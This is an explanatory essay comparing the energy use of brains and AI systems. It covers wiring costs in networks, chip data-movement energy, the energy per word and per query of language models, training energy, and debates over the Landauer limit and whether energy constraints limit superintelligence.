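Researchers can also build a brain feature directly into a network without limiting its wiring. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), the researchers arranged a network's recurrent connections into separate modules or a small-world pattern without changing the number of connections. Performance stayed the same. Their explanation is that these patterns help when wiring is limited, which it was not in their model.

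Results from a real nervous system support the same conclusion. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) uses the measured wiring of a fruit fly's brain as an artificial network. Alternative networks with many more long-range connections were more accurate at visual tasks, but they needed much more wiring in total. The fly's arrangement is efficient for the amount of wiring it uses, but an engineer who doesn't need to limit wiring could get better accuracy from a different one.

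Together these two studies support the idea that wiring costs explain some features of brains, but the same features can have other causes. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), researchers selected networks only for how well they predicted a chaotic system. Connection costs fell anyway, within the range of modularity that allowed accurate forecasts. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks with positions in space but no penalty on distance became particularly clustered. Modules in a trained network are therefore poor evidence that an energy cost produced them, and a large model could develop them without one.

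Different energy costs may even have opposite effects on a network. The networks with a wiring penalty developed units that respond to mixtures of information. But *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* argues that if activity can't go below zero and uses energy, the most efficient code gives each unit a single variable. Brains contain both kinds of unit. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns the length of connections and the other the amount of activity, but we can't predict which code a machine will use just from knowing that brains save energy.

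The results also depend on the penalty the experimenter chooses. In the position-learning study, modularity kept rising with λ when distance was penalized, but otherwise seemed to peak at a fairly low λ. A researcher who tries many values of λ can usually find some that make a network look more like a brain. This is a reasonable way to test whether a penalty can produce a brain-like feature, but it doesn't show that the feature would appear under the constraints engineers actually face.

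The layout of the units matters too. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that spatial networks predicted human brain scans only when their units had the positions of real brain regions. A generic distance penalty may be enough to produce modules, but the brain's specific organization seems to depend on its shape.

Finally, all of these results come from small networks. Ali and colleagues' digit network had about 615,000 adjustable weights, whereas large language models have many billions. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) found that the emergence of efficient wiring depended on network size, so these results may not hold in much larger networks.

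### What uses energy on a chip?

Chips also use energy to move data through their wires. Dally (2022), in Communications of the ACM, compared the energy needed to add two 32-bit numbers with the energy needed to move them.

| Operation on two 32-bit numbers | Energy in picojoules | Relative to the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 0.02 | 1 |
| Move them 1 millimeter across a chip | 1.9 | 95 |
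| Move them 40 millimeters, corner to corner | 77 | 3,850 |
| Send them off the chip | 320 | 16,000 |
| Fetch them from main memory | 1,300 | about 64,000 |

Almost all the energy of a memory access goes to moving the data rather than reading the memory cell. Distance therefore matters on a chip much as it does in a brain. In Dally's example, a large table of numbers spread over 16 chips has to be added up. This takes more than 200 times as much energy when the numbers are scattered at random as when each processor first adds up the numbers stored next to it.

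The ratio of 64,000 leaves out processor overhead and assumes that fetched numbers are used only once. With overhead included, a general-purpose processor uses about 80 picojoules for each addition, and a memory access uses only about 15 times as much. Specialized chips remove most of that overhead. Reuse also lowers the ratio. If a chip fetches two numbers once and uses them in a thousand additions, the fetch adds 1.3 picojoules to each addition, which is 65 times the energy of the addition alone. Running a network on one input at a time allows much less reuse than running it on many inputs together.

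Each branch of a neuron's dendrites can transform its own inputs before passing on a result. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built artificial units with several such branches. A layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs has 64 weights, and so does a layer of 4 units with 4 inputs and 4 branches each (4 × 4 × 4). The second layer does the same amount of arithmetic but sends half as many numbers to the next layer.

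On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, networks with branched units matched ordinary networks of equal complexity with as few as a quarter of the units. The branches mainly reduced the data that had to move between layers. They did not noticeably improve learning, which many researchers had believed to be their main advantage.

This is a fairly good example of a brain feature helping a machine for a reason that also applies to brains. However, the researchers designed the branches themselves and put no communication penalty in the training loss. Their estimates of on-chip savings come from a simplified chip model, and some of the researchers hold patents related to the work.

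### Which choices in large models respond to similar costs?

Engineers reduce the precision of the numbers in large models, for example by storing a weight in 8 bits instead of 16. That halves the data a chip stores and fetches for each weight, and the arithmetic uses less energy. The parallel with brains is fairly close, since precise synapses use more energy and the hungry mice saved energy by giving up precision. But the networks of Schug and colleagues learned which synapses needed to be reliable, whereas engineers more often choose one precision for a whole layer or model.

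Many large language models also activate only part of the network at a time. In a design called a mixture of experts, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights, the experts. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, which resembles a cortex in which most neurons are silent. The resemblance is weaker for wiring. Wu and colleagues point out that experts may sit on different machines, so combining their results can require long-distance communication. The design therefore saves arithmetic but may add the kind of traffic that brains limit most. The idle experts also take up memory, which needs constant power to hold its contents, much as resting neurons need energy to stay ready.

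Energy may not be the main reason for either choice. Epoch AI's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (2023) put energy at a small fraction of the cost of computation. Buying the chips costs more, and moving data takes time as well as energy. By Dally's figures, moving two numbers across a chip takes about 100 times as long as adding them. Lower precision saves energy, time and memory, so its popularity doesn't show that engineers and evolution were solving the same problem.

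Costs also affect a large model at a different stage, when engineers choose its precision, number of experts and size. Training then adjusts the weights to predict text, and the loss usually has no term for energy. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) notes that ordinary processors have no equivalent of the energy a brain uses to maintain synapses, so engineers can build networks with far more connections than would be efficient in living tissue.

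Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, is a partial exception. It is common in large models and closely related to the penalty that Schug and colleagues used to save energy, but engineers use it mainly to make training more stable or to help a model perform well on new data. It treats a connection between distant parts of a chip the same as one between neighboring parts. A smaller weight also doesn't normally save energy on a GPU, because the chip still fetches it and multiplies by it.

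We therefore have some reason to expect a large model to be economical in brain-like ways where engineers design it under similar constraints, such as limits on how much data it moves. The brain's need to save energy gives us much less reason to expect the model's learned weights to form brain-like modules or use a brain-like code. If researchers studying the inner workings of a trained language model find such features, they should look first to its task, data and architecture for an explanation.

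There is more reason to expect brain-like networks in machines with tight energy limits. Achterberg told the University of Cambridge that robots will probably need brain structures similar to ours because they have to constantly process new information with limited electricity. There is less reason to expect this resemblance in systems that run on large computing clusters and do very different tasks. Even for a robot, the details would depend on its hardware. If its chip separates memory from processing, most of the energy goes to fetching weights. A training penalty that reflected this would favor networks that fetch fewer weights, whether or not they resembled a cortex.

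## Does a brain use less energy than an AI system for the same work?

People who want engineers to build more brain-like machines often start by citing the brain's efficiency. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) call brains by far the most energy-efficient computing devices that we know. They put the human brain's 20 watts at less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. This comparison does not account for how much work each system does.

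OpenAI reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day, according to *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates. At 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) per message, the figure OpenAI's chief executive has given, answering them takes about 14 megawatts, as much power as 700,000 brains use. But 700,000 people would each have to answer about 1,400 messages a day, or one a minute around the clock, to match ChatGPT's output. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) argues that comparisons of efficiency are meaningful only if they fix the task and state which energy they count.

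### Energy per word

In a review of brain-inspired hardware, Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares people and language models at conversation, which both can do. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a brain that runs on 20 watts uses

$$\frac{20\ \text{joules per second}\times 60\ \text{seconds}}{200\ \text{words}} = 6\ \text{joules per word}.$$

Someone who speaks at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules a word, and someone who speaks at 300 uses 4. Olin-Ammentorp estimated the energy language models use per word from published measurements of 12 models on recent Nvidia GPUs, assuming two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

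Newer measurements from the same benchmark project agree. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, on a single GPU. In ordinary conversation, it used as little as 0.151 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure.

However, these measurements count only the GPU's energy. A data center also powers ordinary processors and memory, keeps spare machines running for busy periods, and cools everything. Google counted all of this for its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt. Bahi calculates that the active AI chips account for only 58 percent of that.

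The size of the model also matters. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models with more than 200 billion weights use 0.31 Wh, or about 1,100 joules, for a typical query, including the energy used by the rest of the server and the cooling. The median reply was 300 tokens, or about 150 words, so the models use roughly 7 joules a word, slightly more than the brain.

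The brain's energy use per word also depends on what we count. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts, including what the brain uses for seeing, hearing and regulating the body. A brain needs a body, though, and if we count the 100 watts he gives for the whole body, a spoken word takes 30 joules. If we count only the brain's energy but include the whole day, a word takes 144 joules for someone who talks for one hour a day.

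There are many defensible ways to count the energy used, so a difference of two or three times in either direction means little. But the calculation is good evidence against the idea that a brain uses thousands of times less energy than an AI system to hold a conversation.

### Batching

Language models reach these figures only by serving many people at once. Because fetching a weight from memory uses so much more energy than multiplying by it, a chip saves energy by fetching each weight once and using it for many requests. Engineers call this batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

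$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb+k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b},$$

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* the energy needed to fetch the weights, and *m* the energy that each request adds.

We can roughly estimate both constants from Chung and colleagues' measurements of Qwen 3 32B. The model used 0.209 joules per token with 128 requests in a batch and 0.151 joules with 512. Solving the two equations gives a *k* of about 9.9 joules and an *m* of about 0.13 joules. With a single user, the model would need about 10 joules per token, or 20 per word, which is more than three times the brain's figure. It would use less than the brain once it served four users at a time, or about seven if we include the data center's other energy use.

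Two measurements at large batch sizes give only weak support for an estimate at a batch size of one, but other evidence also suggests that unbatched models use much more energy. Oviedo and colleagues compared published results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. A benchmark that ran one request at a time implied about 1 Wh per query after they adjusted for numerical precision. Tests under conditions closer to commercial use implied about 0.05 Wh per query.

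Operators can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because each user waits longer for the next token as the batch grows and each conversation needs its own memory. Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 ordinary conversations at once on one GPU, but only 128 long reasoning tasks.

A brain doesn't need batching, because its synapses store information in the same place where they use it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of a human brain hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of any of the 170 AI chips he examined. The brain therefore has an advantage when a large network must serve a single user without delay. A robot has a similar need, since it can't wait for other robots to send requests before it decides how to move.

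### What a prompt uses today

The table sets recent estimates for commercial AI systems beside the time for which a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Energy | Brain running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | Google's measurement | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Ordinary query to a large model | Microsoft researchers' model | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds |
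| Average ChatGPT query | OpenAI's statement, no method given | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Query with a very long output | Microsoft researchers' model | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes |
| Answer from a reasoning model | Median of ten estimates | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | One user's logs | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One day of a developer's coding agents | Two users' logs | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days |

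The three figures for ordinary chat are recent and agree well, although only Google's comes from measurements of a commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, which implies that it used about 8 Wh at the start of that year, enough to run a brain for 24 minutes. Someone comparing brains and chatbots in early 2024 could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

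Reasoning models use more energy because they write out long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Chung and colleagues found that these models' replies to hard science questions averaged 6,988 tokens, against 717 for ordinary conversation, and used 25 times as much GPU energy each. The extra tokens explain a factor of about ten. Most of the rest arises because long outputs take up more memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch.

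The energy per word depends on whether we count all the output or only the words the user sees. Oviedo and colleagues' long queries produce a median of 5,000 tokens. Dividing 3.91 Wh by all of that output gives under 6 joules a word, close to the brain's figure. But if the user sees only 150 words of it, each visible word takes 94 joules, about 16 times what a brain uses per spoken word.

People also think before they speak. Someone who thinks for ten minutes and then says 150 words in 45 seconds has used 86 joules per word. A sensible comparison between a reasoning model and a person would use finished answers of similar quality and include the energy used for thinking on both sides.

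Agents change the figures much more. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by editing a file, running the code and reading the error message. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat or reasoning tasks. Most of these are tokens the model reads, because it rereads a growing record of its work at every step. As Couch (2026) pointed out in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, figures for a typical query are therefore a poor guide to how much energy an agent uses.

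By Bahi's figure, an agent uses 150 Wh on a task, which is about as much energy as a person's brain uses in a full working day. The agent and the brain therefore use about the same amount of energy on a task that would take the person all day, but the agent uses more than seven times as much on a task that would take the person an hour.

The evidence on agents is still weak. The estimates in *TokWatt* come from the usage logs of two people, Couch and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, whose analysis also appears in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Both had to estimate the energy per token, and no company discloses how much energy a model uses to reread stored text. The estimates for a single task range from 60 to 290 Wh.

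Agents can use much less energy than this. *AgentStop* (2026) measured a coding agent small enough to run on a consumer device and found that the agent used about 3 Wh per failed task, enough to run a brain for nine minutes. The agent's model activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so the chip fetches fewer weights.

Those 3 Wh produced no working code, so we also need to count failures. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures use as much energy as its successes, each finished task takes, on average, twice the energy of a single attempt. People's failed attempts also use energy, but few comparisons include failures by either people or AI systems.

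### Is a word a fair unit of thought?

One objection to the figure of 6 joules per word is that people don't think only in words. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that his estimate assumes language is necessary for effective thought. Zador and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this assumption. Animals plan and navigate without language, and the human language network is anatomically separable from the systems behind other cognitive functions. If speech expresses only a small part of the brain's processing, dividing the brain's total energy use by the number of words makes the brain look less efficient than it is.

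Olin-Ammentorp partly answers this by noting that speech carries information at around ten bits per second, similar to the rates researchers have found when people solve a Rubik's cube or play video games. So speech doesn't seem to be an unusually slow output for a brain. But this rate measures only the brain's output, not how much work the brain did to choose those bits or what else it was doing at the time.

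His other reply is to leave words out and compare single operations. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse does something loosely similar to an artificial network's multiplication by a weight. With an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, a 20-watt brain performs

$$\frac{0.7\times(10^{14}\ \text{to}\ 10^{15})}{20} = 3.5\times10^{12}\ \text{to}\ 3.5\times10^{13}$$

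synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips fall below the bottom of this range. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it, and Olin-Ammentorp expects that the remaining gap could close over the next decade.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The brain's operations per joule rise in proportion to its firing rate, which neuroscientists don't know well. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second for human cortex, the range would be 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per joule. At the four spikes per second that other researchers have assumed, it would be 20 to 200 trillion. Synapses also fail to transmit much of the time, and counting only successful transmissions lowers the brain's figure. A chip's peak rating applies only when the chip never has to wait for data.

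A bigger problem is that comparing energy per operation leaves out how many operations a task needs. A chip could match a synapse's energy per operation and still use a hundred times the brain's energy if its software needed a hundred times as many operations. Olin-Ammentorp himself calls it reductive to treat a synapse's response as a multiplication.

I put more weight on comparisons of whole tasks, though they are possible only where machines can do the work. Zador and colleagues note that no existing robot can make an omelet in an unfamiliar kitchen. We can't calculate an energy ratio for a task like that, and the only evidence of how little energy it can take is that a brain does it on 20 watts.

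### Energy per trained system

The brain's advantage looks largest in learning. Zador and colleagues put the electricity needed to train a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), though they cite no source for the figure. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), so

$$\frac{50\ \text{GWh}}{3.5\ \text{MWh}} \approx 14{,}000.$$

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's energy use instead, since people use their bodies to gather information. That lowers the ratio to about 2,900. By his estimate, 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

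The brain's 3.5 MWh also covers everything else the person did in those 20 years, whereas the 50 GWh covers training alone. We can't easily separate the share of the brain's energy that went to learning, which may be small, since even hard thinking barely raises the brain's energy use. Part of the gap exists because a model trains on much more text than a person ever hears or reads.

But a company needs to train a model only once. It can then copy the weights to as many machines as it likes, while every person has to grow up separately. If one model did work that would otherwise need more than 14,000 newly educated people, training it would use less energy than all their brains used while they were growing up.

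We can also divide the training energy by the number of queries. At a billion queries a day for a year, 50 GWh comes to 0.14 Wh per query, a little under half of what Oviedo and colleagues estimate for answering one. If the model answered only a million queries before its developer replaced it, training would come to 50 kWh per query. This is the same calculation as for batching, with training energy in place of the energy for fetching weights and the number of queries in place of the batch size.

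These calculations leave out much on both sides. A developer also trains experimental models that it never releases, and it may replace a successful model within months. A child needs parents and teachers, whose brains also use energy, and starts life with a brain already shaped by evolution. The ratio of 14,000 is only a rough guide, but the gap for a single learner is probably real, because counting the energy used by the whole body instead of just the brain reduces the ratio only by a factor of five.

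Copying helps only when many users need the same knowledge. A person starting a new job learns colleagues' names and the quirks of the equipment on the same 20 watts as before. A language model usually can't change its weights as it works, and retraining it for one office would spread the energy over very few users. Engineers instead put notes and documents into the model's input, which Zador and colleagues regard as a way to simulate memory without real learning. But the model has to process those notes again or retrieve its stored results whenever it uses them, and this is already a large part of an agent's energy use.

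## Do the brain's energy figures set a limit on future machines?

Large language models already use about as much energy per word as a person does when speaking. Whether later machines could use far less depends partly on physics, which sets a minimum energy for one kind of step that nearly every computer takes. Several writers have compared this minimum with the brain's 20 watts. Some conclude that the brain is already about as efficient as a conventional computer can be, while others conclude that it wastes almost all of its energy.

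### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a device must give off when it erases a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall. The surroundings therefore have to gain at least as much entropy as the cell lost, and at temperature *T* that means absorbing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

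$$kT\ln 2 = (1.38\times10^{-23})\times 310\times 0.693\approx 3.0\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}.$$

At that energy per erasure, 20 watts would be enough for about 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, but it uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one.

Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 turns two bits into one, and nobody can work out the inputs from an output of 0. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backward, so the limit would not apply to those steps. Such machines are possible in principle, though Sandberg notes that they would still need energy to correct errors.

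Cooling a computer also lowers the limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit takes a quarter as much energy as at body temperature. But a refrigerator then has to move the heat to warmer surroundings, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the gain.

The formula has no term for speed, distance or reliability, and a real computer has to keep its bits stable despite the random motion of atoms. If an energy barrier *E* separates a bit's two states, the chance of an accidental flip is roughly *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>. At body temperature, that chance is about 2 percent for a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) and less than 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> for a barrier of 1 eV (1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules), which is 54 times the Landauer limit. Simon Laughlin, who helped draw up the 2001 energy budget, makes the same general point in Scientific American's *The Physical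 Limits to Genius*, where he calls information, noise and energy "inextricably linked".

### How far is the brain from the limit?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy to compute than the thermodynamic minimum. He argued that this is because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite before it can spike again. He granted that evolution can produce nearly perfect machinery, such as the enzyme that makes ATP, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine that enzyme and far less time to refine large brains.

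Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong by orders of magnitude. He estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit on energy efficiency for a conventional computer, one that erases bits as it works, as brains and commercial chips do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he uses this estimate to argue against Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI system could improve itself enormously in a short time.

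The size of the gap matters for that prediction because it determines how much hardware could improve after machines matched the brain. A millionfold improvement would take roughly two decades at past rates, and perhaps much less if AI systems did the engineering. If Cannell is right, a conventional machine as efficient as a brain could not become much more efficient.

His estimate adds the energy needed for synaptic operations to the energy needed to send signals along the brain's wiring. His critics reject both calculations.

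### The energy for one synaptic operation

Cannell treats the arrival of a spike at a synapse as a multiplication. The synapse does this with a flow of ions, and random variation in the flow blurs the result. By his approximation, a result that is precise to β bits needs

$$N\approx 2^{2\beta}$$

charged particles, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many. He assumes 8 bits, which comes to about 65,000 particles. At 0.1 eV each, one operation needs about 10<sup>−15</sup> joules. By his count, the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations a second, so its synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

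A critic who writes as DaemonicSigil replied that no law of physics requires an analog method. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers and then erase 16 bits using as little as 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Making the circuit reliable need not add much energy, because a device can in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place.

Cannell answered that a real digital multiplier needs about 10,000 switches and 100,000 short pieces of wire, which raises its energy use back to roughly that of the analog version. He also considers energy recovery a feature of reversible computers, which his claim does not cover. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) offered money for checks of Cannell's technical claims and found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing for the same reason.

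So the two sides disagree partly about which limit is worth calculating. Cannell's is more useful for predicting the next generation of chips, but we can't use it to predict what engineers or AI systems might eventually build.

Cannell's assumption of 8 bits is a weaker point in his argument. He himself cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. At 5 bits, his formula gives about 1,000 particles instead of 65,000, which lowers the minimum energy by a factor of 64. He replies that the most precise synapses dominate the average, but this depends on how many synapses reach 8 bits.

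### The energy needed to send a signal

For the wiring, Cannell divides every axon and dendrite into segments a nanometer long, about the size of a small molecule. He treats each segment as a device that copies a bit from its neighbor and uses roughly 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, a little under 1 eV, to do so. If the brain has 10<sup>18</sup> nanometers of wiring that carries ten bits a second, signaling needs

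$$10^{18}\times 10\times 10^{-19} = 1\ \text{watt}.$$

With the synapses included, the minimum is between 1.1 and 2 watts. The brain uses 20 watts, which is 10 to 18 times as much.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejects this model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He argues that moving a bit has no minimum energy, since all the data stored on Earth travels around the Sun every year with almost no energy use. On a short wire in a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length at almost the same time, so no segment has to copy the bit from the one before it.

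Byrnes also attributes the high energy use of wires in chips to their voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is much easier. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so sending a signal takes about (500/0.7)<sup>2</sup>, or 500,000, times as much energy as necessary.

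Closing that gap would take a microscopic voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch, such as a tiny mechanical contact that responds to a thousandth of a volt. Byrnes calls energy savings on this scale very hard but not impossible, and he isn't counting on them.

Cannell's best evidence for his model is that it predicts roughly the energy that wires in real chips use. But Byrnes gets a similar figure from the standard formula for charging a wire to 500 millivolts, so the match doesn't favor either account.

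Cannell's picture fits axons better than metal wires. As a spike travels along an axon, it renews itself by letting in ions that the cell later has to pump out, so sending a signal farther uses more energy. That is a good reason to think neurons can't save much energy on communication, but a machine doesn't have to send its signals this way.

### What counts as the brain's necessary work?

Each estimate of the gap divides the brain's 20 watts by the least power that its work could take. The estimates differ mostly because they define that work differently. Sandberg offers two more possibilities. One is a detailed simulation of the electrical currents in a small patch of neuron, which takes about 1.2 million operations a second. A computer that ran one such simulation for each of 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and erased a single bit per operation, would need at least 3 watts. The other comes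 from a study of networks of very simple model neurons, which found that they lose about one bit of information per spike. For 100 billion neurons that each fire once a second, the minimum is less than a billionth of a watt.

The table recalculates these estimates for body temperature.

| What the brain's work is taken to be | Least power | The brain's 20 watts as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Ion currents at every synapse, simulated in detail | 3 watts | 7 |
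| 8-bit analog multiplications, plus wiring (Cannell) | 1.1 to 2 watts | 10 to 18 |
| 16 erased bits per synaptic operation (DaemonicSigil) | 5 to 50 millionths of a watt | 400,000 to 4 million |
| One lost bit per spike | 0.3 billionths of a watt | 70 billion |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within DaemonicSigil's range. Levy and Calvert's factor of 10<sup>8</sup> for a neuron's computation falls between the last two rows. To settle which row is right, neuroscientists would have to know which events in a neuron matter for thinking and which are only how living cells carry those events out. More careful measurements of the brain's energy use wouldn't be enough.

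### Would a limit on efficiency hold machines back?

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, machines may not need to match its efficiency. Poor efficiency matters most when energy is scarce, as it was for our ancestors. A machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would use 20 kilowatts to do the same work. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which is less than most employers in rich countries pay for an hour of work. Cannell expects machines to outcompete brains through scale, speed and power rather than efficiency.

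A machine can also use more power to run faster. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and chips run about a million times faster. Cannell estimates that an artificial brain near the practical limit would use about 10 watts at the brain's own speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. He doubts that the fastest version could work, because a brain-sized device giving off 10 megawatts would become hotter than the surface of the Sun.

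His critics pointed out that this temperature applies only if the device loses heat solely by radiation. Brains and chips both rely on moving fluid to carry heat away. A machine can also be much larger than a brain, although its signals then have farther to travel.

### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Some researchers argue that the energy gap is so large that no power supply could make up for it. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate the power that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system much more intelligent than people, would need. They call their formula the Erasi equation:

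$$E_{\rm ASI}=E_{\rm brain}\times f\times G\times s.$$

Here *E*<sub>brain</sub> is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts, and *f* is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, which they put at 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. They set *G*, the number of people the system has to match, at 8 billion, the world's population. They set *s*, the factor by which it has to surpass them, at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts. A system that had to surpass only one person would still need 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

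The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons for one second took more than eight hours on processors that drew 270 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, which gave 2.7 gigawatts, and then multiplied by about 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than a real brain. (Their inputs actually give an *f* of about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup>, a quarter of the value they use, but this hardly affects the conclusion.)

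The estimate also depends heavily on the other assumptions. A preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), counted only the effort humanity spends on planning and coordination, which it estimated at 8 million brains' worth. It also assumed a slowdown ten times as large as the published paper did. Its result was a hundred times lower, though still far beyond any power supply.

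Both versions assume that an intelligent machine has to do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation, and they rule out shortcuts through clever software. They consider a simplified brain model that needs one-thousandth of the energy, but conclude that this reduction would not be enough.

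The physicist Lawrence Krauss had earlier made a similar argument. He claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the brain's power, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg replied that the energy needed to emulate a brain (reproduce its workings in a computer) is a poor guide to what an AI built from scratch would need. One simplified neuron model produces realistic firing with 13 operations per simulated millisecond, while the detailed model needs 1,200. Purpose-built hardware can cut energy use by another factor of ten to a hundred.

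The largest energy savings may come from doing a task directly in a system's basic operations rather than through deliberate thought. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, but a person needs about an hour. Neurons are fast enough to do much better, but people have to sort in slow, deliberate steps, each of which involves a great deal of neural activity.

Simulation is a poor measure of efficiency because the result depends on which system simulates the other. If a person worked through a processor's operations by hand, one a second, the person's brain would use 20 joules for each. Sandberg put the average for computers at 25 billionths of a joule, so by this measure computers are 800 million times as efficient as brains. Before correcting for speed, Stiefel and Coggan find that brains are 900 million times as efficient as computers. Both results can be right because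 each shows only how wasteful it is for one system to imitate the inner steps of another.

Language models allow a more direct test. Large models use about 7 joules to produce a word, while a 12-watt brain uses 3.6 joules at normal speaking speed. If computers needed 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> times as much energy as the brain, producing one word would take a computer 27 gigawatt-hours.

Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this test, because they don't regard producing text as evidence of human-level intelligence. Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, similarly argue that language models don't attempt the "dynamical thinking" at which people excel. They may be right, but the energy argument still holds only if the missing abilities need trillions of times as much energy as the ones machines already have. A difference that large is very unlikely, because a brain does both kinds of work with the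 same sort of tissue on the same 20 watts.

Energy could still limit how many such machines run at once. If each used 20 kilowatts, the entire generating capacity of the United States, about 1.2 terawatts, would support 60 million of them.

### Hardware, algorithms and the best possible machine

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the brain's hardware is efficient, that its algorithms are efficient, and that no machine could do much better.

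The evidence is strongest for the brain's hardware, judged by what living cells can do. Brains give up speed and precision to save energy, and they store information where they use it. Cannell also points to DNA copying, which takes about four ATP molecules per base pair. Each base pair holds two bits, so copying uses roughly 1 eV per bit, close to what he considers the practical minimum for a reliable bit. This shows that evolution can approach such a limit in one very old process, but it is weaker evidence about a whole brain.

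Cannell concedes that his case for the algorithms is weaker. People can recognize what is in a picture in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred neural steps in a row. But an algorithm can finish in few steps and still use an enormous number of neurons at each step. He adds that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the early visual cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineers found a similar good solution. Since engineers partly modeled those networks on the visual cortex, the similarity is little evidence about very different methods.

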